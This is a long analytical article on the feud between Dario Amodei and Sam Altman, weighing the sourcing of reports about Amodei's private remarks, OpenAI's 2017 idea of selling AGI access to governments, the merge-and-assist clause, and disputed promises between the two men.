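# The Feud Between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman and the Split Between OpenAI and Anthropic

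## What the March 2026 report said and what it rests on

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models, and each is the other's closest rival. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei worked at OpenAI from 2016 until late 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues to start Anthropic. He and Altman were already on bad terms before the split, and they have not made up. In late March 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an account of how Amodei talks about Altman and OpenAI among his own colleagues, and of the old quarrels behind his remarks.

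Keach Hagey, who reported the story, had earlier written a biography of Altman. *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* attributes three remarks to Amodei, all made "in communication with colleagues in recent months". Amodei compared the lawsuit between Altman and Elon Musk "to the fight between Hitler and Stalin". He described as "evil" a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). He also "likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly hawking a harmful product". Hagey wrote that Anthropic's brand strategy casts the company as the "healthy alternative" to those rivals.

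OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who put $38 million into it in its first years, accused Altman and his top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind Musk's back. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case had not yet come to trial when Amodei made his comparison. Hagey gives no context for the comparison and does not say which man was which. The obvious reading is that Amodei saw two bad parties and wanted neither to win.

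In the three remarks, Hagey puts only "evil" in quotation marks. The Hitler–Stalin and tobacco comparisons are paraphrases, so "knowingly hawking a harmful product" may be Amodei's phrase or Hagey's. "Communication" could mean a memo, a talk to staff or a post on Slack, the workplace chat service Anthropic uses. "Healthy alternative" is also in quotation marks, but Hagey names no speaker and writes only that the strategy "is known internally" in those terms. Amodei or the marketing staff may have coined the phrase, or it may just be how some employees talk.

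### The people and the companies

Several of these people were friends, housemates or relatives before they were competitors. According to Hagey, in 2016 Amodei lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Amodei had a doctorate in biophysics and was researching AI at Google. Daniela worked at the payments company Stripe. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members took the dangers of AI seriously earlier than most people. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe, where he had been one of the first employees, and became a regular visitor to the house.

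Brockman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and tried unsuccessfully to recruit Amodei to the founding team. Amodei joined by mid-2016. Daniela followed at Brockman's invitation, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Brockman was now working with two siblings whose house he used to visit, and Daniela was married to Karnofsky, who oversaw him as a director.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory whose stated aim was, and still is, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Musk supplied most of the money until he left in early 2018, and Altman then took over the leadership. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was chief scientist. Amodei became research director and later vice president of research, and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of the models in ChatGPT. These were large language models, programs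 that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the researcher Alec Radford did the early work behind the series. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, left with the Amodeis and went on to lead policy at Anthropic.

When the March report came out, investors valued each company at more than $300 billion, and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic listed first, on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Remarks about which company sells a harmful product and which sells a healthy one therefore had a commercial side from the start, whatever Amodei believes.

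In public, Amodei has explained his departure more mildly. Fortune (2026) quotes him on a group that believed in scaling up AI models and in putting strong guardrails around them: "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together." That explanation is about a shared idea and does not mention Altman. The March report was news largely because Amodei's private language was so much harsher.

### How the wording changed in retelling

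Two of the best-known phrases about the affair, "antidote" and "tobacco industry", come from *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, a summary by the German technology site The Decoder. Hagey's article uses the phrase "tobacco companies" and does not mention antidotes.

The body of the summary departs further from the original. It changes "healthy alternative" to "healthier alternative", which is a weaker claim because a healthier product can still be harmful. It also narrows the target from "OpenAI and other rivals" to OpenAI alone, and attributes the cigarette comparison to unnamed "people at the company" instead of Amodei. Together, the last two changes turn a chief executive's criticism of how an industry behaves into employees' criticism of a competitor they dislike.

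Reports also differ on what Amodei called "mendacious". An earlier source, Goldman (2026), *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, appeared on 5 March, three weeks before Hagey's article. It describes a leaked memo that Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff after OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon and Anthropic did not. In Goldman's account, Amodei calls OpenAI's *messaging* "mendacious" and "safety theater". In Hagey's version he calls *OpenAI* mendacious, and in The Decoder's he calls *Altman* mendacious. The Decoder's version does not badly misrepresent the memo, because Amodei also described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies". But Goldman's article is the best starting point for checking what he said about whom.

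Verbatim copies raise the separate problem of double counting. The Dow Jones newswire carried Hagey's article on the evening of 27 March, and the Greek newspaper To Vima ran the same text with trifling edits, such as "United Nations" for "UN" and "initial public offering" for "IPO". *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, on the Irish business site The Currency, has the identical opening. These are all one source, so finding the Hitler–Stalin remark in several of them is not independent confirmation. The same would apply to a copy in Mint, the Indian business daily, which licenses articles from the Journal.

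### Documents, scenes and interpretation

Hagey interviewed current and former employees of the two companies and others close to the two chief executives, but named none of them as sources. Without knowing who made each claim, readers have to judge it by the type of claim it is.

Some of the report rests on documents. In November 2019 Altman emailed OpenAI's board about Amodei's promotion to vice president, and Hagey quotes him as writing that Amodei had promised "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when colleagues wanted to pursue them. This is about the strongest evidence in the report, because the email has a date, an author and several recipients, and OpenAI could contradict a misquotation by producing the original. But it proves only what Altman told the board, and Amodei may have described his promise differently.

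Much more of the article consists of scenes that somebody remembered. A few months after that email, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. Hagey states this as fact, without attributing it to anyone or giving a competing version. In this account four people were in the room, so it must have come from one or more of them, possibly through friends, some six years later. If it came from the Amodeis' side, it is also an accusation against Altman. It may still be accurate, but readers can't tell from the article.

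Hagey also reports what people thought. She writes that selling AGI to rival powers struck Amodei as "tantamount to treason", a phrase that appears without quotation marks in her report and is her description of his reaction. She also relates what Brockman concluded from an argument in 2016 and how he saw it years later, which only Brockman or somebody he confided in could have told her. This suggests that both camps talked, which makes the history slightly more credible. It doesn't make the three remarks more credible, because those must have come from somebody who heard or read them inside Anthropic, and Hagey does not say whether she saw the messages herself.

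Some of the article is interpretation. Hagey writes that Anthropic's founders left "over concerns about safety" but that their reasons "also include personal wounds that have never healed", among them contests over power and credit. No document could settle how much each reason mattered, and a reader could accept every scene in the article and still weigh the motives differently. The Decoder found plenty of support in the same article for the official story about safety, but also wrote that the breakup "ran deeper than ideology".

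### What later reporting confirmed

Three longer pieces of reporting followed within about six months. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker on 6 April 2026, ten days after the March report. It draws on more than 100 interviews, memos by Sutskever and private notes that Amodei kept for years, according to Generative AI Newsletter's *The New Yorker just dropped a bomb on Sam Altman*. In *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to Altman, ope1 writes that the notes run to more than 200 pages under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". The notes are better evidence of what Amodei thought of Altman than anything in Hagey's article, because he wrote them himself, but they give only his account of people he had fallen out with.

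In June Reuters published an article on the rivalry, available as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. It is mostly about product launches, accounting methods and the race to go public. Like Hagey's report, it relies on anonymous sources, but its sourcing is easier to weigh because Reuters usually states how many people stand behind a claim ("four people familiar with the matter") and mentions when its reporters have seen a document. Reuters also covers an episode that the March report leaves out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly fired Altman, who returned within days. While he was out, directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Fortune adds that Amodei turned the idea down, but it credits Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation. Sutskever's sworn testimony is separate evidence of the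 talks. In a deposition described in The Information's *Artificial Intelligence*, he said that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger.

Technology journalist Kevin Roose produced the most extensive account so far. It appeared as an article in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026 and as a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, which CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) introduced at the start of October. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, notes that Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs.

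龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese summary of Roose's account, reports that Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's Slack, and that during the crisis of November 2023 a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked. This does not confirm Hagey's report, in which "evil" refers to a donation, and the Slack message is more than two years older than the March remarks. It does show that Amodei has used the word about OpenAI in writing to colleagues, which makes Hagey's version easier to believe. In Roose's account, OpenAI employees also privately describe the Amodei siblings as power-hungry hypocrites who make a show of virtue.

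The claim with the most new support is that OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments in 2017 in return for rights to future AGI, an idea that insiders came to call the Countries Plan. Hagey reported it without naming a source. The New Yorker then quoted Jack Clark and a participant in the discussions named Hedley, who was aghast at the idea. It also cited documents from the time, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* recounts. Roose added accounts from five people with knowledge of the plan and a protest email that Amodei wrote in December 2017. Exactly what Brockman and Sutskever proposed, and how seriously, is still disputed.

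The table sets out where the main claims stand.

| Claim | Reported by | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei likened Altman against Musk to Hitler against Stalin | Hagey | Paraphrase of an internal communication |
| Amodei called Brockman's donation "evil" | Hagey | One quoted word |
| Amodei likened rivals to tobacco companies | Hagey | Paraphrase of an internal communication |
| Anthropic's strategy casts it as the "healthy alternative" | Hagey | Quoted phrase, no speaker |
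| Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI or its messaging was "mendacious" | Goldman, Hagey | Leaked memo |
| OpenAI's leaders discussed the Countries Plan | Hagey; the New Yorker, in PC Gamer; Roose, in 龙 | Documents, two named witnesses, unnamed witnesses |
| OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger in 2023 | Reuters, in Daily Sabah; The Information | Interviews, sworn testimony |
| Amodei distrusted Altman before he left | Hagey; the New Yorker, in Generative AI Newsletter; Roose, in 龙 | Amodei's own notes, unnamed witnesses |

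The first four rows, which made the headlines, still rest on a single article. The lower rows have stronger support, though perhaps less than the number of reporters suggests. OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017, and only a handful of them attended the meetings that reporters now describe, so Hagey, Farrow and Marantz, and Roose very likely interviewed some of the same people. When members of a small group tell one another the same stories for years, their versions also tend to become more alike, so agreement between the three accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were strangers. Documents written at the time, such as the 2017 email, don't have this problem. A named witness like Clark can at least be held accountable for what he says, although he now works for Anthropic.

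The syndicated text of the March report contains no reply from either company and does not say that either declined to comment. Both companies declined when Reuters asked about the rivalry between the two chief executives in June. OpenAI has answered on only one point, which does not concern the three remarks. It told the New Yorker that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations, and it told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Hagey had used the same verb in March, when she wrote that the idea was "briefly batted around the organization", so OpenAI's side may have contributed to that sentence.

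## Who should know about powerful AI, and who should control it

Brockman and Amodei disagreed in 2016 about whom to tell how fast AI was advancing, and in 2017 about whether governments should be able to buy it. These are separate questions, since someone can want officials to know about a technology without wanting them to own it, which was roughly Amodei's position. Brockman wanted the whole country to know, and a year later, by most accounts, he proposed selling AGI to a handful of states.

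### Telling the public or the government first

The earlier argument took place at the Delano Avenue house, before Amodei joined OpenAI. According to Hagey's account in To Vima, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky were debating the right way to build AI. Brockman said that if the technology was going to change everyone's life as much as they all expected, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views to the public. Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive topics such as the speed of progress.

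Brockman appeals to consent, arguing that people whose lives are about to change should hear about it. Hagey gives no reasons for Amodei's view. Amodei may have worried that a public forecast of rapid progress would also reach investors and foreign governments, who might respond by racing to develop powerful AI.

Brockman concluded that Amodei and Karnofsky didn't want the public to know about developments at the frontier of AI. This goes further than what Hagey reports them saying, since telling the government first doesn't rule out telling the public later. Years afterwards, Brockman decided that the exchange illustrated a core philosophical difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hagey reports no later comment from Amodei or Karnofsky.

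Amodei's later conduct doesn't fit that interpretation well. Hagey herself calls him one of the loudest voices warning about AI's effects on society. By August 2026, his campaign for regulation was prominent enough that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei may have changed his mind since 2016, or he may think discretion no longer served a purpose once chatbots had made the progress obvious. In either case, the conversation is more useful as evidence of how Brockman sees Anthropic than as a guide to how Anthropic behaves now.

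OpenAI's practice in those years was mixed. In April 2018 Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, testified before a House subcommittee. His main subjects, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), were ethics, the workforce, and measuring and forecasting AI. Forecasting is very close to the topic Amodei had wanted to take to the government first, and a congressional hearing informs the government and the public at the same time.

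Private briefings are harder for outsiders to check. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Landymore's summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He told them OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied that he had "heard things". One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman had made it up as a sales pitch. That is a single unnamed official's judgement, and Landymore prints no reply from Altman. But it illustrates a problem with telling the government first, because officials then depend on information from someone who may want their money.

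### How a coordination proposal became a fundraising idea

Money was also behind the 2017 dispute. In a timeline published while it was fighting Musk in court, OpenAI (2024) says it realised early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for the computing power to build AGI. That autumn Musk demanded majority equity in a planned for-profit company, absolute control of it and the post of chief executive. OpenAI refused, saying his terms would have given him unilateral control of the organisation and its technology. The timeline gives only one side of a legal dispute, but both sides agree that money was short. Musk was leaving, and nobody had yet replaced him as a funder.

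That same autumn, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders. Hagey doesn't name the adviser, but PC Gamer identifies the presenter as Page Hedley. Hedley, who was looking for ways to avoid a global arms race, suggested that OpenAI could coordinate among AI companies, and later between them and the US government. The eventual aim was something like an international regime for advanced AI.

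This gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), so as not to destabilise the world order. 龙, summarising Roose's account, attributes the plan to both Brockman and Sutskever, while Hagey and Landymore name only Brockman.

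Several people who heard the idea were appalled. Hedley told the New Yorker that the idea's supporters did not dispute that AGI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, yet asked "what if we sold it to Putin?" Another listener told Roose that it sounded like a pitch for a crazy start-up in which governments would eventually pay for everything.

Amodei considered quitting. In December 2017 he set out his objections in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. According to 龙, he wrote that the plan would intensify an arms race instead of easing it, might lead to human-rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He insisted that OpenAI should optimise for the benefit of humanity. 量子位 explains two of these points. Countries differ in their political systems and aims, so OpenAI could lose control over how its buyers used AGI. A laboratory that sold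 future access would also struggle to show that it was still working for everyone.

Sources disagree about why OpenAI dropped the plan. Both Chinese summaries of Roose's account say that OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft came in as an investor. PC Gamer, following the New Yorker, writes that OpenAI gave it up only after employees discussed quitting, and Landymore adds that this happened some months after Brockman raised the idea. Microsoft did not announce its $1 billion investment until July 2019, 19 months after Amodei's email, so if OpenAI dropped the plan within months, it must have had another reason. Both explanations may be partly right. The threat of resignations could have ended the discussion in 2018, and Microsoft's money (whose terms started a new quarrel) could then have removed the reason to reopen it. Hedley thought that Altman, who was in charge by then, always gave more weight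 to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

### What the buyers would have got

The story was circulating long before the March report. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* covers a 2024 podcast interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year. He said he had heard "from multiple people" that the leadership once planned to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. This is hearsay from someone with a grievance, and OpenAI disputed his description of the company's work in general. Still, he outlined the plan nearly two years before Hagey did, so the story can't have originated in the bad feeling of 2026.

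The versions differ mainly in what OpenAI would have offered and to whom.

| Account | What governments would have paid for | Which governments |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Al-Sibai | AGI, through a bidding war | United States, China, Russia |
| Hagey, in To Vima | AGI, through a sale | Nuclear powers of the Security Council |
| The New Yorker, in PC Gamer | A stake in OpenAI, perhaps through a bidding war | World powers including China and Russia |
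| Roose, in 龙 | Rights to future AGI, through an auction | The United States and other major powers |
| Roose, in 量子位 | At first a joint project, later priority access to AGI | At first many countries, later the United States, China, Russia and others |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. "Selling AGI", "auctioning the rights" and "priority access" could all describe the same proposal, because AGI did not exist in 2017 and any buyer would have been buying a promise. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), an English summary of Roose's article, also refers to access and names the same three countries as Aschenbrenner.

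The accounts differ more importantly on whether the countries would have shared AGI or competed for it. According to 量子位, the only account that describes a change over time, OpenAI's leaders first imagined an international alliance that would develop AGI together, share the gains and manage the risks, but the idea then turned into a contest for early access. If that is right, it explains much of the disagreement about what happened, because OpenAI describes the alliance and its critics describe the contest.

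OpenAI called the New Yorker's description of the discussions "ridiculous" and denied that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. The denial is firm but fairly narrow. A company that had discussed auctioning priority access could still say that it never considered selling AGI itself. The denial could also mean that OpenAI as an organisation never adopted the idea, even if Brockman and Sutskever argued for it in meetings.

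Amodei's email is the best evidence against a broad reading of the denial. He sent it to the people making the proposal, when they could have corrected him, so he probably described something they would have recognised. The email isn't conclusive, because a joint project that included China and Russia might also have made him worry about human rights. A reply from Brockman or Sutskever would help a great deal, but neither 龙 nor 量子位 mentions one.

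In all the versions in the table, governments pay for a claim on future AGI. Nearly all of them include China and Russia, by name or as members of the Security Council. OpenAI agrees with its critics that its leaders discussed some arrangement between nations and that nothing came of it. None of the accounts gives a price or describes an offer to Beijing or Moscow. They differ most on how serious the idea was. Hagey makes it sound like a passing thought, while PC Gamer, citing the New Yorker, reports that it was popular with executives. Most likely, Brockman did propose that governments compete for access, and some colleagues liked the idea, but the company never approached China or Russia.

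### The case for selling AGI to governments, and the case against

According to 龙, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI would matter so much to national security that states would sooner or later take it from any private company that built it. They reasoned that OpenAI might as well sell it in advance and use the money to develop it. Sutskever seems to have still believed the premise in 2023, when, according to Fortune (2025), drawing on the book *Empire of AI*, he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments around the world to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection.

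Even if he was right about that, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should have sold to several governments. The American government is best placed to seize an American company's technology and could also forbid its export to China or Russia, so the premise supports a deal with Washington but gives little reason to sell to other governments.

Brockman's reason for inviting the others was stability. If one nuclear power had AGI and its rivals did not, the rivals might feel threatened enough to do something drastic. Hedley summed up what he took to be the logic as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" This refers to deterrence, in which no nuclear power dares to attack another because each could retaliate. But deterrence is an argument for supplying all five powers at about the same time, which is hard to reconcile with auctioning AGI for the highest price. If OpenAI had guaranteed AGI to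 all five, none of them would have had much reason to outbid the rest.

Clark described the scheme to the New Yorker as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He said the arrangement "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Suppose China and the United States are each deciding whether to fund OpenAI. If China pays, the United States must pay too or face a rival that has AGI when it does not. If China doesn't pay, the United States can gain a lead by paying. China has the same incentives, so both countries pay, neither gains an advantage, and AGI arrives sooner.

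This is why Amodei's point about an arms race seems to me the strongest objection to the auction.

The auction would have raised money only if governments feared one another, and Hedley had meant his presentation to reduce that fear. Altman's reported warnings to US officials about a Chinese AGI programme relied on the same fear, though the US government was the only prospective buyer.

Hagey's comparison with treason suggests that Amodei objected to Russia and China in particular as customers, a complaint that a sale to Washington alone would have met. The email, as the Chinese summaries report it, also makes a broader objection based on OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity, which an exclusive deal with the United States would have strained as well. His position had a weakness, though, because OpenAI still needed billions of dollars, and anyone able to supply them was likely to want something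 in return, as Musk had. Neither summary of the email mentions another source of money.

Who should hold powerful AI has since become a public question. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes technology leaders lobbying Washington with rival plans that differ over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. On its website, OpenAI favours a future in which "power is broadly distributed" and not concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. A sale to five governments would be hard to reconcile with that. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Brockman himself argues, with Altman, that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

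In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). This position is much closer to what Hedley presented in 2017 than to Brockman's version of it.

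## Trust: the promises Amodei says were broken

Altman's speech to the Security Council would probably not have reassured Amodei. By 2020 Amodei objected to Altman's views about AI and also thought nobody could rely on his word. According to 龙, Amodei had come to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator and kept a record of the times he thought Altman had misled him.

Some of the stories about Altman support a charge of bad judgement but not one of bad faith. In 2020 he wanted the rapper Kanye West to try GPT-3 early, shortly after West had posted a video that seemed to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark objected, and the invitation came to nothing. Both 龙 and 量子位 list this among the episodes that weakened the Amodei camp's trust. But Altman's colleagues knew about the idea and were able to stop it, so it doesn't show that he was dishonest.

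Colleagues who disagree about safety can still write down a compromise, but it only works if they all keep to it. Trust mattered especially at OpenAI because many of its safeguards were promises about what it would do years later, once AGI was close.

### The promises of 2018

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after a round of layoffs. According to Hagey in To Vima, Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Soon afterwards, at a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had made a second promise, which gave Brockman and Sutskever the power to dismiss him if they were ever unhappy with his performance.

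Farrow and Marantz later asked Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about this second promise for their New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. They describe a secret agreement that Altman would become chief executive and would resign if the other two judged it necessary. Altman disputes that description and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman says that Altman volunteered the promise, that he and Sutskever objected to it, and that it was "purely altruistic". But all three confirm that the pact existed, while the promise to Amodei has weaker support because it rests on Hagey's unnamed sources.

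Altman could technically have kept both promises. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive without running the company, and Brockman and Sutskever could have held a similar power. But Amodei had wanted to keep authority away from them, and Altman had given them authority over his own job. Altman had a strong reason to keep them both happy, since he would have to resign if they agreed that he should.

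Hagey also doesn't say which promise Altman made first, though the order matters. He either kept quiet about the pact while giving Amodei his assurance, or made the pact later and undermined an assurance he had already given. Either way, Amodei had good reason to feel misled, although Altman may have said nothing literally false.

OpenAI's board also had grounds for complaint, because hiring and firing the chief executive was its job. Farrow and Marantz write that directors were alarmed when they later learned that Altman had "essentially appointed his own shadow board".

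### The merge-and-assist clause and Microsoft's veto

Amodei's most serious accusation concerns the charter OpenAI published in April 2018. In its merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The aim was to prevent a last-minute race, in which a leading laboratory might skip safety tests to stay ahead of a close rival. If the rival helped instead, the leader could take its time.

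Amodei had argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew. It would have required OpenAI to give up competing just as AGI was about to become enormously valuable. A nonprofit funded by donations could promise that fairly easily, but in 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which would want a return and so would have much more to lose.

Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might turn out to be AGI. The worry held up Microsoft's investment for months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but the fear explains why Amodei treated the clause as urgent. If AGI could be one training run away, OpenAI might have to honour the promise while its contract with Microsoft was still in force.

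According to the New Yorker, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top. In Roose's account, as 龙 summarises it, this meant that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way for OpenAI to merge with a safer project and assist it.

Suppose another laboratory is two years from AGI and has better safety practices than OpenAI. To help it properly, OpenAI would have to hand over its researchers, computers and models, most simply by letting the other laboratory buy OpenAI. If Microsoft can forbid the purchase, OpenAI's promise to help would depend on Microsoft, which never made that promise. Microsoft would have to consent just when its stake was about to become most valuable, and a competitor would benefit.

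Farrow and Marantz report that Altman accepted the demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that somebody had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said later. When he raised the matter with Altman, Altman told him the contract contained no such provision. Amodei then pointed to the passage, read it out and got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

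The 80 per cent figure seems too high. A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from ending a competing project, sharing its safety research or lending staff to another laboratory. Investors also commonly ask for a say over mergers, so Microsoft may not have been targeting the charter. But if Amodei's account is right, the veto removed the most effective way of keeping the promise, and protecting that promise had been his first request.

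The two Chinese summaries of Roose's reporting differ on what happened. In 龙's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the term. Amodei was convinced that Altman was lying, and had either given way because he was in a hurry to close the deal or never raised the term at all. In 量子位's version, Altman first said he would take care of it, then failed to get the term into the contract and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. 量子位 also reports that Altman doesn't remember the dispute.

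These versions may describe different conversations in the same negotiation. If Altman said that Microsoft had refused, he may have been telling the truth, and in that version Amodei only suspects that he lied. It would be much harder to excuse Altman for denying that a provision existed while a colleague was holding the text. Even then, he might not have been lying. He might not have known what was in the final draft, though that would be careless for a chief executive closing a deal of that size.

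Other evidence could settle much of this. The contract would show what veto Microsoft obtained, Microsoft's negotiators would know whether Altman had asked them to give it up, and the colleague Amodei called on could say whether Altman denied what was written. So far the detailed story comes mainly from Amodei. Altman says he doesn't remember it, which neither confirms nor denies it.

Written records did not settle another dispute from the same period. OpenAI was creating a company with capped profits for investors, and Karnofsky, a director, objected that the plan badly undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time cited by the New Yorker, he voted against it, but a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might invite an investigation into the new structure. The minutes show an abstention, apparently entered without his consent. OpenAI gave the magazine those minutes and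 said several employees remembered him abstaining. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he isn't a neutral witness, but producing the minutes doesn't prove they are accurate.

OpenAI has never used the clause to join another laboratory. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment the charter called on OpenAI to stop competing. That goes a little too far, because the clause also requires that a safety-minded project be ahead of OpenAI, and Altman had not named one.

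### The accusation of plotting

Relations were bad enough by early 2020 that Altman confronted Amodei and his sister Daniela in the conference-room scene Hagey described. According to Amodei's notes, reported by The New Yorker, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that the siblings had been plotting a coup. Amodei wrote that Daniela "lost it" and then brought in the executive Altman had cited, who contradicted Altman.

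A person briefed on the exchange told Farrow and Marantz that Altman then said, "I didn't even say that," and Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

Hagey's scene therefore has better support than it did in March, though less than three separate accounts would normally give it. Amodei wrote the notes, the person briefed on the exchange may have heard about it from the siblings, and Hagey didn't identify her source, so all three accounts could come from the same two people. Altman's reply is more useful because he agrees that he accused the siblings of something. It is still disputed whether he claimed that an executive had told him and then, with the executive standing there, denied having said so.

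Altman may have had some reason to be suspicious. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, sat on the board, so the siblings had unusually direct access to Altman's superiors. During 2020 their group opened private Slack channels, and by the end of the year they were planning a rival company. APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile, accuses Amodei in its headline of trying to force Altman out. A headline is weak evidence, and the siblings denied plotting at the time.

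Even if they had encouraged colleagues to complain to the board, that would not necessarily have been a coup. Directors can't oversee a chief executive if they hear only from him. A real plot would also not have excused Altman for misquoting an executive, if he did.

### Two lists of GPT-3 customers

Later in 2020, OpenAI let selected customers try GPT-3 through an API, which lets outside software use the model. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers had been approved. According to 龙, Altman sent him a list, and Amodei said he later found a longer one that Altman had never mentioned.

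量子位 adds that Amodei suspected the leadership of bypassing the normal approval process to bring in business faster. Its article places this before the Microsoft investment, which can't be right because GPT-3 came out the year after Microsoft invested.

Of the incidents, this one is the weakest evidence against Altman. A customer list changes as new customers join, and two departments can easily keep different versions. Altman may have sent the one he had. The incident would count heavily against him if he knew about the longer list when Amodei asked, but neither summary offers evidence that he did or reports what he says about it. Still, the second list came after the argument over Microsoft, so it must have looked to Amodei like the same behavior again.

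Amodei's notes raise a similar worry, because someone who writes down each time he feels deceived will fill hundreds of pages without recording the promises that were kept. He was also unusually guarded. Z Finance reports that at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. It also reports that some Anthropic staff joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome" (Sama is Altman's nickname). A person who talked with him at the time told Roose, in 龙's summary, that unless Amodei threw a fit, Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours. This may describe Altman accurately, but it also shows how little benefit of the doubt Amodei was giving him by then.

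### The board's reasons for dismissing Altman

In November 2023, nearly three years after Amodei left OpenAI, people he did not work with were making much the same complaint about Altman. OpenAI's board fired Altman that month, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Tech Brew, the directors alleged that he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols.

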